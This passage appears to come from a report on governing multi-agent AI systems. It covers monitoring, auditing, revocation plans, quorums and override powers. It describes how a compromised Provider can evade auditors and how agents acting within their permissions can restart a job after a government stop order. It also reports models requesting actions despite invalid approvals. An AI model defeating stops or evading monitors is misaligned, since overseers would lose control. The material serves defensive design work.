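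Special hardware or protected software can also reduce the number of replicas needed. *Right to History* (2026) describes earlier research that gave each replica a small protected memory where it could add entries but never change them. A replica then couldn't send two agents conflicting messages without leaving evidence. The system could tolerate just under half of its replicas sending false messages, up from just under a third, with a slowdown of about 4%.

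The arithmetic assumes that replicas fail independently. Castro and Liskov recommend that replicas have different software, operating systems, passwords and administrators. If four identical replicas share one administrator, a single stolen password compromises all of them. A shared bug can also make them all fail, as in Google's outage, when the same faulty code crashed in every region. Replication also doesn't restrain an operator who legitimately controls every replica, a problem the next section covers.

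Replication also doesn't prevent leaks. Each replica needs to read the data to make decisions, so an attacker who controls any one of them can copy it, and adding replicas increases that risk. The governance agent should therefore store as little private data as possible. For instance, it needs a record that a supplier has passed its check, but not the confidential files behind the result.

### Monitoring the Provider's work

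Laws and colleagues also tested two cheaper defences, monitoring and auditing. Both let a wrong decision go through and try to discover it quickly.

In their monitoring design, the cloud operator that hosts the Provider compares what users asked for with what happened in the database:

1. A trusted program in front of the Provider records every request and response. Each request has a unique number.
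2. A separate verifier reads the changes to the database and matches them with the requests.
3. If the Provider reported success but the database didn't change, it may have ignored the request. This would reveal a false confirmation of a revocation. A change that matches no request suggests that someone inserted it.
4. When a request and a change do match, the verifier checks that the change is the one the user asked for.
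5. The verifier keeps its own record of what the database should contain and uses it to recheck every decision about who may contact whom.

A change can take a moment to reach the verifier, so the verifier waits before raising an alarm. A longer wait reduces false alarms but gives an attacker more time. The tests used a wait of 100 milliseconds, calculated to avoid nearly all false alarms between the east and west coasts of the United States. The verifier detected every attack introduced in the tests, and throughput stayed at about 95% of normal.

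This result depends on an honest verifier and a complete record of requests. The design assumes that the attacker controls neither the verifier nor the record, and controls at most a minority of the Provider's replicas. If the same administrator ran the Provider and the verifier, one stolen password could compromise both.

### Sending test requests

Auditing doesn't require access to the Provider's servers, so customers who distrust the host can do it themselves. Every few seconds, an auditing agent makes requests with known correct answers:

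- It tries to register a user with invalid credentials. The Provider should refuse.
- It registers an agent, revokes it and then tries to reach it. The Provider should refuse.
- It registers two agents whose policies forbid them to contact each other and tries to connect them. The Provider should refuse.
- It registers two agents whose policies allow contact. The Provider should connect them.

The expected number of detections in a period T is approximately:

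E = ⌊mT/δ⌋ × α × q

Here m is the number of checks in a cycle, δ is the length of a cycle, α is the probability that the Provider misbehaves on a request, and q is the probability that a check detects the misbehavior. The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number.

In the experiment, each cycle took 15 seconds, the Provider misbehaved on 30% of requests, and a check always detected misbehavior that affected it. The team didn't simulate attacks on the verification of users, so only three of the four checks could find anything. For one minute, this gives:

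E = ⌊3 × 60/15⌋ × 0.3 × 1 = 12 × 0.3 = 3.6

The number of detections in the test was close to this prediction. With 12 independent checks, the chance of finding nothing in a minute is 0.7¹², or about 1.4%.

A patient attacker would be much harder to find. If the Provider misbehaved on one request in 1,000, the same checks would find a problem about once every 83 minutes. Auditing also assumes the Provider can't distinguish auditors from ordinary users, but an attacker who only wants to keep one revoked payment agent working doesn't need to. The Provider can treat everyone else correctly, so α is zero for the auditors' test agents and the auditors find nothing. The company should therefore run some of its tests on real agents, for example by checking that a blocked agent can't reach the actual payment agent.

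Auditing reduced throughput to about 85% of normal when the team set test requests at a quarter of the total load. Fewer tests would reduce throughput less, but detecting an attack would take longer.

### Reserving the strongest protection for sensitive agents

The last defence Laws and colleagues propose is to divide agents among separate groups of servers, each with its own level of protection. A router sends each request to the right group. The payment agent could use replicas that must agree, the planning and billing agents could use monitored servers, and an agent that only searches public registers could use ordinary ones. With ten groups, an attacker who compromised one would reach only about a tenth of the users and agents.

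| Defence | Effect on wrong decisions | Throughput compared with normal | Time to set up contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicas that have to agree | Prevents them if at most f of 3f + 1 replicas lie | About 1% | 2.5 seconds |
| Monitoring | Discovers them, usually within a fraction of a second | About 95% | 0.3 seconds |
| Auditing | Discovers some of them, after seconds or hours | About 85% | 0.3 seconds |
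| Mix of one group with agreeing replicas and nine with monitoring | Prevents them for the chosen agents and discovers them for the rest | Depends on how many agents use each group | 0.6 seconds on average |

The average for the mix is slightly misleading, because agents in the protected group still wait about 2.5 seconds. The router also needs protection, since an attacker who controlled it could send the payment agent's requests to a weaker group.

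Whether late discovery is good enough depends on what can happen before it. If the Provider wrongly lets two agents schedule a meeting, someone can cancel it, but if it lets an attacker's agent reach the payment agent, money may leave before anyone reads the alarm. Repairing the Provider doesn't end that contact, because SAGA's agents use their tokens without going back to the Provider until the tokens run out. The payment agent has to cancel any token it issued during the attack.

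For payments, preventing wrong decisions is worth a few seconds' delay. A company that can't afford to run replicas that must agree on a decision can still ask its bank to cap daily transfers. The governance agent can't change that cap, so the cap limits the loss even if every other protection fails.

### How DigiNotar lost its authority

Web browsers have faced the same problem on a much larger scale. They rely on certificate authorities, organisations that vouch for a website's identity by signing a digital certificate. In 2011, an intruder used the Dutch authority DigiNotar to issue false certificates, and browser makers eventually had to revoke their trust in DigiNotar itself. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), in *Black Tulip*, the report of the security company Fox-IT's investigation, reconstruct the events:

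- **17 June 2011:** The intruder enters DigiNotar's outer network.
- **10 July:** The intruder issues the first false certificates.
- **19 July:** Staff repair a routine test that had stopped working. It shows that the certificates issued don't match the company's records. DigiNotar revokes the false certificates it can identify and soon believes that it has contained the problem.
- **4 August:** Attackers begin using a certificate that DigiNotar missed, for Google's websites, on a large scale. They target about 300,000 users, nearly all in Iran, and can probably read their email.
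- **28 August:** A Gmail user asks about a browser warning on a public forum. DigiNotar revokes the certificate the next day.
- **1 September:** DigiNotar's status service starts approving only certificates on a list of known valid ones.
- **3 September:** The Dutch government withdraws its trust in DigiNotar, and most browser makers that haven't already done so follow.
- **20 September:** A court declares DigiNotar bankrupt.

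The routine test was a simple form of monitoring that compared two records which should have matched. It found the attack as soon as the test was working again. A company should therefore treat a broken check on its governance agent as an emergency, even if nothing else seems wrong.

The logs were much less useful. DigiNotar generally kept them on the same servers that the intruder had compromised, and the investigators found signs of tampering. Suspicious entries could still be clues, but their absence didn't show that nothing had happened. The investigators identified 531 false certificates and knew the list was incomplete.

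DigiNotar therefore couldn't solve the problem by revoking the false certificates one at a time. According to *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, the only remedy was to remove DigiNotar from every browser. ENISA also notes that an independent auditor had checked the company every year. Those audits evidently didn't ensure that DigiNotar followed basic security practices, which is a reason to test what a governance agent does as well as review its procedures.

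DigiNotar's owner at first expected minimal impact, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. Removing a larger authority would have been more disruptive. ENISA cites Comodo, which had about a quarter of the market and suffered a similar attack the same year. It suggests that authorities of this size may be too large to fail. A governance agent can become too large to fail within a single company. If no other agent can work without it, managers may leave it running even when it is compromised.

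### Public logs

The DigiNotar breach helped bring about Certificate Transparency, a system of public certificate logs. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) describes the updated system. A certificate authority submits each new certificate to logs run by other organisations, and each log returns a signed timestamp. Many browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with timestamps from at least two logs. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

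The logs are designed so that nobody can rewrite them without detection. Software computes a cryptographic fingerprint of each entry, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this until a single fingerprint represents the whole log. Changing any old entry changes that final fingerprint. Anyone who saved an earlier final fingerprint can ask for proof that entries have only been added since then. These proofs are small; *Right to History* cites a design that needs only 3 kilobytes for a log of 80 million events.

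Laurie and colleagues state that the logs make it possible to discover a false certificate but don't prevent an authority from issuing one. A dishonest log could show different versions to different readers, so readers need to compare the fingerprints they receive.

Somebody also has to read the logs. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains how the company missed twelve unauthorized certificates for its own service, which translates website names into network addresses. A certificate authority called Fina issued them between February 2024 and August 2025, apparently for internal testing, and they appeared in the public logs. Cloudflare runs a service that warns customers about this problem, but the alerts didn't cover certificates for numerical addresses. Cloudflare also received too many alerts to review by hand, so it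 hadn't switched them on for all its names. It began investigating in September 2025, after outsiders noticed the certificates, and found no evidence that anyone had misused them.

A governance agent could use the same method. It would log every new agent, permission, policy version and revocation, and the gates would reject any token or policy without a receipt from the log. An attacker could still approve a false agent but couldn't hide the approval. The log would reveal the company's suppliers, so the company should give access to only a few outsiders, such as its bank and accountants. Alerts should cover only unexpected events, such as a new agent with permission to make payments, or people will stop reading them.

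*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes two ways to check a company's claim that its agents' logs are complete and tamper-proof. One compares the log with a checkpoint held by another party, such as yesterday's fingerprint of the log, and the other compares it with a record that the agent doesn't write. These checks can reveal tampering, but they don't prove that the log is tamper-proof, and they can't show that it includes events missing from the second record. In the purchasing department, the accountants could keep the fingerprints and compare the log with the bank statements.

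Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations whose agents work together keep a shared log, in which each organisation signs the record of its own agents' actions. The signature commits the organisation to its version of events, but doesn't prove that the actions happened.

### Planning a replacement

Plans like the one DigiNotar needed became an industry-wide requirement 14 years later. In July 2025, the CA/Browser Forum, an association of certificate issuers and software makers, adopted *Ballot SC-089* (2025) with no votes against. The ballot requires every issuer of website certificates to have a plan for revoking large numbers of them at short notice, and to test it every year. The plan must state what would trigger it, who does what and how customers will find out. *CA/Mass Revocation Events*, guidance from Firefox's maker, Mozilla, required a complete plan by September 2025, and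 Mozilla's *Enhancing CA Practices* adds that outside assessors will check it.

The organisations that rely on an authority need a plan too. *Preparing for and Responding to Certification Authority Compromise and Fraudulent Certificate Issuance* (Turner, Polk and Barker, 2012), a bulletin from the US standards agency NIST, advises them first to find out how far the attacker got. If the attacker only tricked the authority into issuing a false certificate, revoking that certificate is enough. If the attacker controlled the authority's systems or copied its signing key, the organisation has to replace every certificate from that authority.

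An attacker with that much control can also sign false revocation lists, which make false certificates look valid. The gates therefore can't rely on a compromised governance agent to tell them that it is compromised. They need a separate source for that warning, and the company has to set it up in advance, along with the rest of the plan:

| What to prepare | Reason |
|---|---|
| Written triggers, and the names of people outside the governance team who can order a replacement | Those who run the system may believe too soon that they have contained an attack, as DigiNotar did |
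| A list of every gate and agent that relies on the governance agent's key, with an owner for each | A forgotten gate would keep accepting the attacker's tokens |
| A standby governance agent with its own keys, passwords and administrators | Building one during an emergency takes too long, and an attacker could use shared passwords to take over both |
| A recovery key, stored offline, that tells the gates to trust the standby | An attacker with the old key could otherwise choose the replacement |
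| Copies of the policies and delegation records, stored elsewhere | The current database may contain false permissions |
| Contact details for staff, suppliers and the bank, also stored elsewhere | The attacker may control the usual channels |

Turner and colleagues warn that some programs have a certificate built into their code, so replacing the certificate means updating the program. A gate with the governance agent's key built in would have the same problem, so the company should check how the key is stored before it buys the gate.

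In the purchasing department, a replacement could then go like this:

1. The people named in the plan order the replacement by phone and use the recovery key. The gates stop all payments and new delegations.
2. Staff copy the old system's disks as evidence and disconnect it.
3. Every gate removes the old key and installs the new one. Tokens and policies signed with the old key stop working.
4. Staff load the last policies they can verify into the standby and restart the version numbers. The attacker may have given a false policy a very high number, which would make the gates reject every later one as out of date.
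5. The owners register their agents again, after proving who they are. The standby issues tokens only to agents on this new list. DigiNotar's status service eventually used the same approach, because a list of known false certificates could never be complete.
6. Finance compares all payments since the last date it can trust with the orders and bank statements. Everyone whose password may have leaked changes it.
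7. The company revokes a dummy agent to test the new system, then restarts the real agents in stages, with low payment limits.

Some work can continue during at least part of a governance agent's replacement. The last of DigiNotar's government certificates stayed valid until 28 September 2011, and many of its other certificates until 1 November, because withdrawing them affected each service differently. The Dutch tax administration kept some even longer, with extra security. The purchasing department could likewise let its agents search public registers during a replacement while staff pay urgent invoices by hand.

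The *Mass Revocation Incident Preparation and Testing Plan*, a template for certificate authorities, allows companies to test their plans through simulations, discussion exercises or controlled technical trials. A discussion can show that nobody knows who may order a replacement, but only a technical trial will find a gate that still accepts the old key. The trial also measures how long the switch takes. If it takes two days, finance needs enough trained staff to make payments without the agents for that long.

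## Dividing override power among operators, users and governments

Whoever controls a governance agent can misuse it, even if it works perfectly. Suppose the purchasing department rents its governance agent from a software company, the operator. The operator could raise the payment agent's limit to $1 million, block a supplier that competes with one of its own businesses, or keep an agent running after finance has revoked it. Extra replicas of the governance agent don't prevent this, because the operator can change them all.

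### One final authority

The main argument for a single final authority is speed. If an attacker uses a planted invoice to hijack the payment agent, one person on duty can stop the agent in seconds, while three people in different offices may need an hour to agree. A single authority also settles conflicting orders, such as when finance tells the bank's gate to pay a supplier and the security team tells it to refuse.

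Having a single final authority also makes responsibility clear. When a committee approves a bad payment, each member can claim to have relied on the others. The final authority has to be a person or an organisation because, as Reid and colleagues point out, nobody can sanction an AI system or hold it answerable for what it does.

There are four arguments against giving the operator sole authority. The operator may misuse its power. Someone else may gain control of the operator by buying, bribing or threatening it. One wrong rule reaches every agent at once, as Google's blank policy fields did. A supplier that the operator has wrongly blocked can appeal only to the operator.

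Speed matters most when someone has to stop an agent, and the risk of abuse matters most when someone wants to give an agent more power, so a company can use a different rule for each.

### How permitted actions can defeat a stop

A legitimate authority can also lose its power to stop a system without anyone taking that power away. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) defines "capture" as a situation in which a public authority can no longer carry out a control function it has declared essential, such as stopping a computing job, and has no independent way to restore that function. The authority may still own the machines and have the legal right to order the job stopped.

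In their example, a government has just stopped a high-risk AI job on a military computing system. Five agents run the infrastructure. During an emergency, four different offices have each approved one rule that gives the agents more freedom. The agents can then restart the job in two ways:

- **By copying it.** The scheduling agent labels the job critical and creates a standby copy. The stop covers only the copies that existed when the government gave the order. The continuity agent, which keeps critical jobs running, therefore starts the new copy.
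- **By voiding the order.** The planning agent labels the job critical. The cyber-defence agent then flags the official who ordered the stop, because that official isn't on the emergency roster. The flag cancels the order, and the continuity agent restarts the original job.

Each agent acts within its permissions, and none could restart the job alone from the normal starting state. Five agents can form 31 groups, and 10 of those groups could defeat the stop. The four emergency rules can combine in 16 ways, counting the case with no rules, and 7 of those combinations make a restart possible. No rule is dangerous by itself, so an office that reviewed only its own rule would find nothing wrong.

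Leftover records make the problem worse. If a flag from an earlier audit is still in the system, the planning and continuity agents can restart the job without the cyber-defence agent. If the job already has a critical label and a standby copy, the continuity agent can restart it alone.

Sahoo and Shenk worked this out by hand for an invented system whose agents follow fixed rules. They ran no code or experiment, so the figures show what the permissions allow, not what real agents would do. The link between a flag and a cancelled order is an assumption. The copying route has a real counterpart in Kubernetes, a popular system for running programs across many machines. Kubernetes continually compares what is running with what its settings specify, so it restarts a program that someone has stopped without changing the settings.

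The example covers only rules that conflict by accident. Sahoo and Shenk's threat model also includes agents that influence later jobs through shared records, agents that resist being stopped, people who seize the same controls, and a provider that the government depends on.

### Safeguards and their costs

Sahoo and Shenk propose several safeguards, including these:

| Safeguard | What it does | Main cost |
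|---|---|---|
| Terminal stop | Keeps the stop order where agents can't change it. Nothing may restart the job until the authority lifts the order. | Legitimate restarts have to wait if the record is unavailable |
| Independent monitoring | Shows officials what is running, using evidence that the agents don't control | Expense, and extra work to handle classified information |
| Independent recovery identity | Lets officials give orders even if the usual login system has locked them out | Creates a new target for attackers, and is useless without independent monitoring |
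| No self-declared priority | Prevents the agents from labelling a job critical | Approvals take longer |
| Expiring emergency roles and records | Ends an emergency role unless someone other than its holder renews it | Agents lose some useful information |
| Shared veto | Requires several bodies to approve the most important changes | Paralysis |

With monitoring and a recovery identity, officials can notice the restarted job and stop it again, but the continuity agent can restart it every time. To keep the job stopped, officials must either use the terminal stop or revoke the agent's right to restart anything. Revoking that right also prevents the agent from repairing legitimate jobs, and it has to happen no later than the stop, or the agent can restart the job in between.

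The terminal stop also has gaps unless it covers renamed copies, blocks jobs of unknown origin, and prevents restarts when agents can't reach the record. With those additions and emergency roles that expire, no group of agents could defeat the stop under any combination of the four technical failures in the model.

A recovery identity is independent only if the agents can't alter, impersonate or revoke any part of it, or interfere with the network, power or staff it relies on. A separate login page that uses the same identity server doesn't qualify. In the purchasing department, the head of finance could have an emergency key that the bank checks without going through the governance agent.

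A shared veto risks paralysis because each additional body may be absent or object. If five bodies must all approve a change and each is independently unavailable 5% of the time, approval is impossible about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵).

A veto also preserves whatever the system is already doing. A deadlock over new permissions leaves the old limits in place, which is usually safe, but a deadlock over a stop order leaves a dangerous system running. The veto should therefore apply only to orders that give the system more power, not to orders that restrict or stop it. Sahoo and Shenk recommend narrow vetoes with a time limit, so that one body can't block a change forever. The policy then has to state what happens when the time runs out. If the change takes effect automatically, an attacker with one ally among the bodies can get it through by waiting for the veto to expire.

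### What a quorum proves

A gentler form of shared power is a quorum, the minimum number of independent parties that must agree before an order takes effect. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, which separates the right to send messages from the right to approve and the ability to act, gives a measure of how much protection a quorum provides. It calls this measure the authority cut:

κ(x) = min |Q|, over all groups Q that may authorize x

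Here x is an action, such as a payment, and Q is any group of key-holders whose signatures are enough to authorize it. The authority cut is the size of the smallest such group, which is also the minimum number of key-holders an attacker must corrupt to authorize x. It is one if a single signature is enough and two if the action needs signatures from any two of three key-holders.

Under a two-of-three rule, one corrupt key-holder can't produce a valid approval for a $100 expense claim that nobody has really approved, even by signing twice, but two corrupt key-holders can. The money still doesn't move until an agent requests the payment and the gate accepts the signatures.

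The measure holds only if each key-holder controls a separate credential that nobody can forge or share, and if honest key-holders refuse to sign claims they can't support. Every payment also has to pass through a gate that checks the signatures.

In one experiment, four models received approvals with invalid signatures. Llama 4 Maverick requested the action anyway in 54.2% of trials and Nemotron 3 Super in 52.1%, compared with 0.8% for GPT-5.4 and none for Claude Sonnet 5. The gate blocked every request because fixed code checked the signatures, so a quorum works even when a model ignores invalid approvals. A company testing its agents should record requests as well as completed actions, since completed actions alone would not show how often a model requests something without valid approval.

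A quorum can't establish that a claim is true, so the gate will accept a false claim if enough key-holders sign it. In another experiment, Llama never completed a false request when too few key-holders were corrupt and always did when enough were. The researchers had selected Llama partly for its behaviour in a pilot, so the result mostly confirms that the mechanism works as designed and has this limitation.

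Signatures can also make other parties less careful. Claude and Nemotron were 33 to 42 percentage points more likely to act on a false claim when it came with authenticated, delegated authority. The increase was similar for true claims, so the models became more willing to act without getting better at spotting false claims. A second key-holder should therefore check the facts, for instance by calling the warehouse, before relying on the first key-holder's signature.

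Stricter rules may also discourage legitimate work. In one test with a two-of-three rule, Claude took the protected action in only 0.8% of the cases that justified it.

### Choosing the number of approvals

Suppose the purchasing department wants a quorum for raising the payment agent's limit. The three key-holders are the head of finance, the head of security and a manager at the bank. At any given time, each has a 1% chance of being corrupt and a 5% chance of being unavailable, independently of the others. These figures are invented, but they show how the rules compare:

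| Rule | Corrupt key-holders can approve a false order | Too few key-holders are available |
|---|---|---|
| One key-holder decides | 1% | 5% |
| Two of three must agree | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| All three must agree | 0.0001% | 14.3% |

The calculation for two of three adds the chance that exactly two key-holders are corrupt to the chance that all three are. The calculation for availability works the same way:

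- Abuse: 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003
- Unavailability: 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007

Requiring approval from two of three key-holders makes abuse about 34 times less likely than relying on one, and the company can still act when one person is on holiday. Requiring all three makes abuse extremely unlikely but delays one request in seven.

Corrupt key-holders can also refuse to sign legitimate orders. If we count these refusals, the company can't get a legitimate order approved about 1% of the time when two of the three key-holders must sign, and about 17% of the time when all three must.

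The benefit of dividing the keys depends on the key-holders deciding independently. Suppose all three ask the same language model whether to sign and always follow its advice. If an attacker has a 1% chance of controlling the model, the chance of abuse is 1% under every signing rule, the same as with one key-holder. If the model is unavailable 5% of the time, nobody can sign during that time.

Even a small shared weakness can add more risk than independent errors do. If the key-holders otherwise err independently but there is a 0.1% chance that one attack on the model fools all three, the risk under the two-of-three rule rises from 0.03% to 0.13%. Buying models from three companies may not solve this. Sahoo and Shenk warn that different systems may share a provider or training data.

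Another weakness of a quorum of agents is that one person can own several of them. Reid and colleagues cite researchers who examined Moltbook, a social network with more than 1.5 million AI agents, and could identify only about 17,000 people behind them. A quorum should therefore count owners with verified identities rather than agents.

### One to stop, two to restart

The three key-holders can use different rules for different orders. If any one of them can stop the payment agent and two have to agree to restart it, the same assumptions give these results:

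| Order | Key-holders needed | Corrupt key-holders can give the order | Too few key-holders are available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Any one | 3% | 0.01% |
| Restart | Any two | 0.03% | 0.7% |

If stopping the agent also required two key-holders, the company would be unable to do it 0.7% of the time. Letting any one key-holder stop the agent makes that failure 58 times less likely, but there is then a 3% chance that at least one key-holder is corrupt and can stop it for no good reason.

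This tradeoff works for the purchasing department because staff can pay urgent invoices by hand while the agent is stopped. It would be a bad one for a system that controls a hospital's power supply, where a stop could kill someone. In that case, one key-holder could be allowed to reduce the system to a safe minimum, while a full shutdown could require two key-holders.

A corrupt key-holder could also stop the payment agent again after every restart. The company could let the other two key-holders suspend that person's key if both agree. Two corrupt key-holders could then suspend the honest one's key, but the chance of this is at most 0.03%, and they could already restart a hijacked agent.

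### Trust without a central authority

A quorum still makes one decision that binds everybody, but some designs let each agent decide for itself. *PANDA* (Laws and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) proposes a system with no Provider. Laws and Nita-Rotaru, two of the three researchers who attacked SAGA's Provider, argue that a central authority becomes a bottleneck and a single point of failure, and that agents with independent owners may have no party they all trust.

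PANDA uses a web of trust, an idea from email encryption in the 1990s. A new agent must prove its identity to one or more existing members, who then sign certificates for it. Each certificate contains the new agent's key, identity and abilities, and the date it was issued. Each agent chooses a starting point, either itself or a founding member, and a maximum number of certificates to follow from there. It trusts every member it can reach within that limit.

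For example, suppose the planning agent trusts agents up to two certifications away from itself. If it has certified the billing agent, and the billing agent has certified a supplier's sales agent, the planning agent trusts both. It doesn't trust an agent that only the sales agent has certified.

Laws and Nita-Rotaru simulated 1,000 agents that each needed two certificates to join. With a limit of three steps, agents that started from a founder trusted nearly 70% of the others, while agents that started from themselves trusted nearly 100 agents. More than 99% of the trusted agents were still running, but that figure doesn't measure whether they were honest. Two hostile members could vouch for any number of false agents under a two-certificate rule.

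When members disagree about whom to trust, nobody settles the matter. The planning agent may accept a sales agent that the payment agent rejects, and each simply works with the agents it accepts. Members who are working on the same task do need a common plan, and PANDA offers three ways to get one:

- A lead agent makes the plan and can change it.
- Agents work in a line, and each can rewrite the steps that remain.
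- Agents propose plans, rank them and drop the least popular until one is left. After each step, a vote of more than two-thirds can reopen the plan.

These methods determine what a team does but don't control who may belong to the network. PANDA can evict an agent that seems to have crashed, but an agent that learns of its eviction can cancel it by announcing itself again. This is sensible when the eviction was a false alarm, but it means that eviction wouldn't keep a hostile agent out. A company that joined such a network would still need its own controls on access to its bank account.

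### Agreements between organisations

*JustAct* (Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen, 2025) keeps a small set of shared rules and leaves the rest to each member. The framework is meant for cases such as hospitals sharing patient records, where some of the rules, like the records, are confidential. For instance, a rule that mentions a patient's consent to cancer research reveals that the patient has cancer, so the members can't simply publish all their policies to one another.

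In JustAct, members adopt a few shared agreements, which they seldom change. Each member also makes its own statements, such as "this laboratory may read our X-rays", and sends them only to those who need them. An agent that wants to act has to put together a justification from these pieces. The action is permitted if the justification passes three tests:

- It is valid, which means that the combined rules don't produce an error.
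- It is sourced, which means that the named authors really made all the statements in it.
- It is based on an agreement that is currently in force.

Anyone who receives the justification and knows the current agreements can run the tests and get the same answer, without seeing the other members' policies. Esterhuyse and colleagues verified with a proof-checking program that later statements can't make a permitted action forbidden.

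Suppose a supplier and the purchasing department agree that nobody may read a member's price list without that member's consent. The supplier can then, in effect, veto the planning agent's access to its prices by withholding the statement of consent, because the agent can't justify reading them without it.

An objection is less effective than withheld consent because the acting agent chooses which statements to include, and could leave out one that says "nobody may read our prices". Members therefore have to write the consents they care about into the agreement from the start.

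Members' rules can also contradict each other. In one example, Amy's rule is that she leads if Bob leads, and Bob's rule is that he leads if Amy doesn't. No answer satisfies both, so the software marks the question of who leads as unknown and still answers unrelated questions. The members then have to resolve the contradiction themselves.

If members change an agreement, the change applies only to later actions. JustAct doesn't specify who may change the agreements, and if one member can do it alone, that member becomes the central authority. The framework defines which actions are permitted but doesn't guarantee that agents take only those, and an auditor may discover a forbidden action only after it has happened. The bank's gate should therefore check the justification before a payment goes through.

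### Agents that cross organisational boundaries

Most companies will meet these problems when their agents start dealing with other companies' agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations by how much governance the agents have in common:

| Situation | Who governs | When the parties disagree |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation owns all the agents | That organisation | It decides, and can stop any agent |
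| Several organisations share an agreement | Each governs its own agents. The members or a marketplace set the shared rules. | They use the dispute process in the agreement |
| Agents meet on the open internet | Each organisation governs only its own agents | Each can withdraw its own agents, but nobody can enforce a shutdown across all of them |

The middle case is difficult because no organisation can reverse a completed deal by itself. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its limit only when negotiations began, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The seller now has a deal, so the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process, which moves at human speed.

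Several controls would have helped. The buyer's agent could have checked its authority again just before committing, and both agents could have confirmed the terms in a standard format that people can review. The marketplace could also have delayed every deal for a cooling-off period. These controls work only if the shared agreement includes them, since the buyer can't impose a delay on the seller.

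A marketplace can have considerable power over its members' agents. In another of Reid and colleagues' examples, sellers' pricing agents learn to collude, and the marketplace detects the pattern and automatically suspends the agents from trading. The sellers have no reason to stop the collusion themselves, because they all profit at their customers' expense. But suspended sellers need someone other than the marketplace to hear an appeal, especially if the marketplace sells competing products.

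Reid and colleagues advise companies to assume that any other agent on the open internet may be hostile. A company can give its agent a very narrow task, or let it deal only through services that verify identities and keep records. In both cases the company should cap its potential losses and decide in advance when to withdraw. The purchasing department could let an agent collect quotations from unknown suppliers but bar it from anything that commits the company to pay.

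### Who must be able to stop a system by law

Contracts bind only those who sign them, so some decisions about override power are made by law. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. A system that orders brackets for a purchasing department would probably not count as high-risk.

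The law requires the provider to build the system so that the people overseeing it can ignore, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 also requires that when a system remotely identifies someone from biometric data, such as a face, at least two people separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

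These duties don't apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, it postponed the start from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Article 14 doesn't mention helper agents that a system has started in other organisations, and it doesn't require the stop button to work when the provider's own login system fails. A company could therefore have a stop button that satisfies an inspector and still be unable to end the work its agents have delegated.

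Members of the US House introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, but a bill gives nobody new powers until it becomes law. Any kill switch law has to settle who may use the switch. It can require companies to build one that they control themselves, let a regulator order a company to use it, or give the government direct control.

### A government override

The strongest reason for a government override is that a company may not want to stop a system that harms other people. The sellers in the marketplace example gain from high prices. Sahoo and Shenk point out that cloud providers earn money by keeping systems available, which gives them an incentive to restart systems that stop. A government can also act against several companies at once, while no company can switch off another's agents.

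The main objection is that an override strengthens whoever holds it. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that this applies to their own safeguards. Where a ruling party already dominates other institutions, a reliable way to stop AI systems could make them more obedient to that party and harder for courts or parliament to check. A government could also use fear of AI to justify surveillance and secrecy, or switch off a system because its opponents rely on it.

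Direct control has practical problems too. One switch for many companies would be a valuable target for attackers, and a mistaken stop would affect all of them. Officials may stop a system without knowing what depends on it. If a company works in two countries and one orders a stop while the other forbids it, verifying both signatures won't determine which order the gate should follow. Sahoo and Shenk list such conflicts among the legal questions that governments should settle before engineers settle them by default.

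A power to order a stop is easier to defend than direct control of the switch. It could work like this:

1. A regulator signs an order that names the system, the legal grounds and an end date.
2. The company's gate stops the system at once. The order can't restart the system, change its rules or give the regulator access to its data.
3. An independent monitor checks that the system and its copies have stopped.
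4. A judge reviews the order within a few days and can extend or cancel it. The company and its customers can argue against it.
5. The regulator publishes the order, unless the judge agrees to a delay.

This arrangement makes stops faster, but some will be unnecessary and will last until the judge reviews them. It also follows Sahoo and Shenk's advice that no single office should hold the terminal stop, the independent monitoring and the recovery identity together. They concede that dividing these powers reduces the risk of abuse but can't eliminate it where someone has already captured the institutions. If the same party controls the regulator and the judge, the second approval adds as little protection as a second key-holder who relies on the same model as the first.
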